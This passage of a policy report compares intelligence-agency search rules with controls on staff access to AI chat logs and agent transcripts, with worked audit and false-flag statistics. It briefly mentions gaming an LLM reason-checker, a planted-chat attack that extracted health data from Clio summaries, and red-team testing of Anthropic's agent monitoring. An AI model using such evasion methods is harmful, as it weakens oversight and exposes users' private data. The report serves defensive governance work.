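| Search thresholds | NSA analysts ran over 2,000 unapproved searches in five days; after software blocked such searches, the agency reported one in four years | Strong when software enforces them | A search tool that opens only flagged conversations |
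| Written reasons | Nearly all recorded FBI searches for Americans followed the rules once agents had to give reasons first, but several reforms came together | Weak on their own | A case note with facts about the account |
| Prior approval | Improper FBI batch searches nearly disappeared once lawyers approved every batch | Fairly strong | A colleague's approval before anyone opens a group of accounts |
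| Opt-in defaults | Under an opt-out, about 85% of one set of NSA queries broke the rules; the effect of the FBI's opt-in is unknown | Moderate | Search tools that leave out consumer chats unless the investigator selects them |
| Full audit | Reviewers checked every FBI search labelled as being for an American, but the participants filter recorded nothing | Strong for recorded searches only | A check of every entry in the access log |
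| Outside overseers | Overseers blocked 114 searches of SWIFT data; Britain's commissioner acted only after MI5 reported itself | Strong if they can stop a search | A reviewer whom customers appoint |
| Data left with its source | The NSA held fewer Americans' call records, but bad data from phone companies led it to make unlawful requests | Mixed | Storage in the customer's cloud account |
| Aggregation | Clio exposed coordinated abuse, but planted chats could extract an illness in tests | Moderate for research, weak for investigations | Summaries of groups of conversations |

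### Rules in software and rules left to memory

The NSA's suspicion threshold is the clearest comparison because the rule stayed much the same while its enforcement changed. An AI company's search tool could likewise refuse to open a conversation unless the investigator has an open case, the conversation has a current flag, and any approval is still valid. Software can check these facts instantly, but it is less reliable at judging whether the investigator's written reason is good enough. A language model could read every reason and send the doubtful ones to a person. But investigators would soon learn which phrases get past the model, so people should also read a random sample of the reasons it accepts.

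Someone also has to test the block. The company could create artificial accounts and have a tester attempt every forbidden search on them each week. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent for giving this kind of job to an outsider. In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one within a day.

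### Filters and agents count as searches

The FBI recorded what agents typed into a search box but missed what they clicked on. A company can avoid this by defining a query as any operation, by a person or a program, that uses a name, account, topic or pattern to pick out stored conversations. Under this definition, sorting a flagged cluster by account name is a query, and so is asking an AI agent whether a customer has done anything similar before.

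An agent might run 400 searches to answer that one question, each with a different term. If the access log contains only the investigator's question, the company has repeated the FBI's batch job, in which one reason covered hundreds of searches. The agent should have no more access than the investigator, record each search, and stop for approval before searching an account that the case note does not mention.

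Agents also make it harder to decide what counts as a "view". Anthropic's Access Transparency log for business customers records a view only when a person views the content. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 of a law firm's messages and writes a two-page summary for an Anthropic employee, who never opens a message. The summary could reveal a client's merger, yet it is unclear whether the firm would see an entry in the log. When an employee reads a summary about an identifiable customer, that should count as a view.

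Classifiers that scan all traffic also fit the definition, but a record of every scan would be too long for anyone to use. The company could instead approve each type of scan once, in writing, stating what it looks for, which traffic it covers and what happens after a match. Using a scan for a new purpose would require another approval. If the NSA had needed this kind of approval for its alert list, someone would probably have noticed that most of the numbers on it had never met the threshold.

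### Listing the copies before promising deletion

A company that promises to delete logs within 30 days is claiming that every copy, on every system, will be gone by then. MI5 could not have made that claim truthfully, and a coding error like the FBI's could make it false without anyone noticing.

An AI company's inventory would have to include backups, case files, engineers' debugging copies, training sets for classifiers, and anything preserved for a court. Each entry needs an owner and a deletion date. The company could test the inventory by sending artificial conversations containing unusual strings through each product, then searching its storage for those strings after the deletion date. This would catch broken deletion software and, if the company also searched systems outside the inventory, unlisted copies.

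If the company publishes the promise before any engineer has checked it, its lawyers will be defending an unverified statement, as the NSA's lawyers did for more than two years. A company that has not finished its inventory could name the systems its promise covers and add others as it checks them.

### An audit that survives reorganisation

Reorganisation and vacancies weakened the FBI's audit office and PCLOB, although nobody abolished them. Companies reorganise more often than governments do, and an audit team that reports to the head of safety can quickly lose its independence.

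In April 2026 the House of Representatives considered moving one check on FBI searches out of the bureau. The House Rules Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026) would have required the FBI to send its written reasons for every search for a US person to the civil liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each month. That officer would have had to review each reason and refer bad searches to an inspector general. FBI staff who knowingly and wilfully broke the search rules could have faced five years in prison. Section 702 lapsed without these changes. Moving the check would have protected it from a reorganisation of the FBI, but one administration could still have weakened both offices, since both belong to the executive branch.

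A company could promise its business customers, in their contracts, an outside audit with a fixed term and budget, and agree to tell them if it dismisses the auditor. It could also bar investigators from keeping flagged conversations past the ordinary deletion date if a quarterly audit report is a month late, which would give managers a reason to keep the audit going. Dutch law used a similar default when it required the intelligence services to destroy data that nobody had assessed.

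### Where the comparison fails

Most of the agencies' rules begin to protect people when an analyst runs a search. At an AI company, classifiers have already scanned every conversation by then, so a threshold for searching cannot prevent that. It can still determine what happens after a match, including whether a person reads the conversation, whether the user loses access, and whether the company keeps the text longer.

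AI companies would also have far more to review. The FBI searched for 7,413 US-person terms in all of 2025. A large chatbot service could produce that many false flags in a day, which is too many for any team of lawyers to consider one by one.

The third difference is that delay can do more harm. Waiting a day for an overseer's approval does little harm when the evidence is a bank transfer from last year, but an AI agent can attack many systems in an hour, so approval the next morning may be useless. The company could let software block a request or pause an account immediately, but still require approval before anyone reads the conversation. Pausing an account without approval is easier to justify than reading its logs because staff can reverse a mistaken pause with little harm to the user.

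### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier detects 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent ones.

- True flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False flags: 99,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 10,000

The classifier correctly clears 99.99% of innocent conversations, though only about one in 112 of its flags is correct. If false flags were random, a person with 1,000 conversations a year would have roughly a 10% chance of getting at least one that year. But most false flags would fall on people such as nurses, novelists and security researchers, some of whom would be flagged every week.

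Suppose a second, slower model reads only the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. The last column instead assumes that the second model tends to repeat the first one's mistakes and keeps 20% of the false flags.

| Per day | One stage | Two stages | Two stages with similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations flagged | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
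| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 29% | 3.9% |
| Human reading at ten minutes each | 1,682 hours | 47 hours | 347 hours |
| Innocent conversations in storage if the company keeps flagged ones for two years | 7.3 million | 146,000 | 1.46 million |

Using two good stages instead of one would reduce the number of people the company needs reading full time every day from about 210 to six. It would also miss nine more attacks a day, on top of the ten that the first classifier missed. That tradeoff is obviously worthwhile for spam, but for biological weapons a company might accept many more false flags to catch one more real case.

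The last column shows the risk of using two similar classifiers. If both react to the word "exploit", the second adds little. The company can measure this by running both on a set of innocent conversations that the first has wrongly flagged, and it should repeat the test whenever it changes either classifier.

The last row concerns retention. If the two-year period starts with the first flag, the company keeps millions of innocent conversations for two years. It could start that period only after the second stage or, better, after a person has confirmed the flag. Unless the danger is extreme, it should also wait for the second stage before pausing accounts, because pausing them at the first flag would affect up to 10,000 innocent users a day.

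### What an audit of 300 accesses misses

Suppose that 1% of the occasions on which staff open a conversation are improper, and an auditor checks a random sample of 300. The chance that the sample contains no improper access is:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.049

So the auditor would report a clean result about 5% of the time. Under the two-stage system, reviewers open 281 conversations a day, or about 102,600 a year, so if 1% of those were improper, the auditor could miss more than 1,000 improper accesses.

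A sample of 300 is much less likely to catch rare breaches. If one access in 1,000 is improper, the auditor has a 74% chance of finding none, even though about 100 occur each year. She would need to check about 3,000 accesses to reduce that chance to 5%. These figures assume that she recognises every improper access she checks. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding none in 300 checks when 1% of accesses are improper rises from 5% to 22%.

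Deliberate snooping is probably rarer still, so random samples are a poor way to find it. Software can check every entry for signs of it, such as a reviewer who keeps returning to one person, opens conversations that no one assigned to her, or searches for a colleague's name. People could also check all 281 daily openings, which at five minutes each would take about 23 hours, or three people's working days. Without the second stage, people would open all 10,090 first-stage flags, and auditing those openings would take 105 people.

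### One rule set for three kinds of log

The following rules would apply to every log that contains users' conversations or agent transcripts.

1. The company lists every system that stores conversations, and every type of automatic scan.
2. Before opening a conversation, an investigator records facts about that account. A second person approves any search covering several accounts, and any search for a journalist, politician or religious leader.
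3. If someone's life is in danger, the investigator may search first. The second person reviews the search by the end of the next working day.
4. A conversation keeps its ordinary deletion date after someone opens it, unless the investigator marks that conversation as relevant. The same date applies to copies in case files.
5. The access log records each search, its reason and the permission in force at the time. Auditors check every opening within two weeks.
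6. Staff may report evidence of a serious crime that they come across, but may not search for crimes outside a short published list. Separate staff decide on police referrals and on the use of conversations for training.
7. If an audit report is a month late, the company loses its power to keep flagged conversations longer until the report appears.

The two-week limit in the fifth rule is necessary because conversations are deleted after 30 days. An auditor who arrives later can read the reason given for a search but not the conversation itself, so she cannot judge whether the reason was true.

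Other rules would differ between the three kinds of log:

| | Consumer chats | Business traffic | Internal agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investigators can search | The last 30 days, even if the user keeps older chats | The last 30 days, in the customer's storage | One year of tests; 90 days of employees' runs |
| Who reads flagged conversations | The company's reviewers, after the second stage | The customer's staff, or a cleared outsider if the customer is a suspect or disputes a flag | The company's safety staff |
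| Longer retention | 90 days at a time, up to two years, if someone outside the team agrees | The same, with an entry in the customer's log | For as long as an incident investigation lasts, with a yearly review |
| Who audits access | An outside firm that reports to the board | An inspector whom customers choose and pay | Outside evaluators |
| Notice | To the user when the case closes, unless it would help an attacker | To the customer within two business days | To employees before they use the agents |

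Limiting how far back investigators can search consumer chats would be the largest change from current practice. Users' wish to keep their history is no reason for investigators to search five years of it. The company could keep older chats available to the user but block its investigation tools from searching them.

The periods are judgements, and a company could improve on them by publishing, for each confirmed case of misuse, the age of the oldest record that helped find it. If no record older than 12 days had helped in a year, the company would have grounds to shorten the window.

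Computing would be a modest expense. At Clio's 2024 price, processing all 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000 a day, and processing only the 10,090 flagged ones would cost about $5. Review and audit in the example would also take nine people's work each day, and running an inventory and secure tools would add to the cost.

The larger drawback is that the company will miss some misuse. An attacker who waits 31 days between steps never has two steps inside the window, and a company that learns of a new method cannot look for it in last year's chats. Requiring approval for searches across several accounts will slow some investigations of the coordinated attacks that justify keeping logs. Some investigators will also avoid searches they ought to run, as FBI witnesses said had happened at the bureau. The company should count refused and abandoned searches and have someone check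 a sample of them for missed threats.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to keep data that identifies people only as long as its purposes require, without setting a number of days. The organisation must be able to show that it complies. The law's preamble calls for time limits for deletion or for periodic review. The rule set fits these requirements fairly well, especially if the company publishes evidence for its 30-day window. Keeping a wrongly flagged conversation for two years would be hard to defend once a reviewer had found the mistake.

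The law also protects third parties, regardless of their nationality, so it covers the father whose blood test his daughter uploaded. Setting a deletion date does not solve the problem this creates, because the GDPR permits the use of health data only on certain listed grounds, and a company's general interest in preventing misuse is not one of them. The daughter's explicit consent could cover only her own health data, not her father's. Summaries from a system like Clio fall outside the law only if they are anonymous, and the planted-chat attack is a reason to test whether they are before keeping them for years.

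The EU AI Act of 2024, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

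An ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not high-risk under the Act, so the six-month rule does not justify keeping everyone's chats that long. If an employer uses a recruitment product built on Claude, the product's maker and the employer would normally have to keep the logs, but Anthropic could still delete its own copy after 30 days. A company that itself sells a high-risk system needs an addition to the rule set. It could keep a record of events, such as the time, the software version, the result and any human correction, for six months, and delete the conversation text sooner where the record makes sense without it.

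### Could the new outside evaluators inspect log access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside evaluators in late 2026, but mainly to study how AI models behave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR assesses risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices. Its assessment could include how staff use customers' conversations, but employee-like access does not guarantee this, since most Anthropic employees cannot open those conversations.

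OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or analyse AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Assessors can access monitoring systems, which is close to having access to the logs, but the stated focus does not include customers' traffic.

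The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how a request to inspect log access might be handled. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine OpenAI's alignment tests and many transcripts from training and evaluation. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, and can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator could therefore ask for the access log and, if refused, at least make the refusal public, though the request would be well outside this pilot's purpose.

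Critics think OpenAI delivered less than it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had spoken of "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees it falls short of the pledge.

Redaction might be less of an obstacle for log access than for research on models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Counts of how often staff opened conversations, and how often they did so improperly, would reveal almost nothing to a competitor about how to build a model, so a company would need a different reason to redact them.

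A restriction on publishing what employees say would matter more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Several of the NSA's snooping cases came to light through confessions, and one through a remark to a colleague. If a reviewer told an evaluator that her team looked up celebrities, and OpenAI didn't confirm it, the evaluator would need to find those searches in the log before publishing. A search that left no entry would be the hardest to prove. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

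Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would suit a log audit fairly well: detailed public reports at least every quarter, narrow redaction rights, and a way to take unresolved concerns to the board. They would also have the company log the evaluators' activity, which is essential if evaluators can see users' conversations. Their minimum scope covers monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment, so an audit of who reads users' chats would be an addition.

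The auditors should not take copies away. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If auditors kept copies of users' conversations, a court could obtain them from the auditors as well as from the company. For most checks, the auditor needs only the log entry, the written reason and the outcome. If those leave a doubt, she can read the conversation on the company's premises.

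A small first assessment could test Anthropic's claim that every internal tool that can reach the covered business content records each view. An evaluator could create artificial customer accounts, try to open their messages with each tool, and compare the attempts with the log entries. METR's earlier pilot needed one person for three weeks, and this test might take about as long. OpenAI's Tetali has said that his team wants to work with others on standards for private infrastructure, and using the same test at both companies would let customers compare them.
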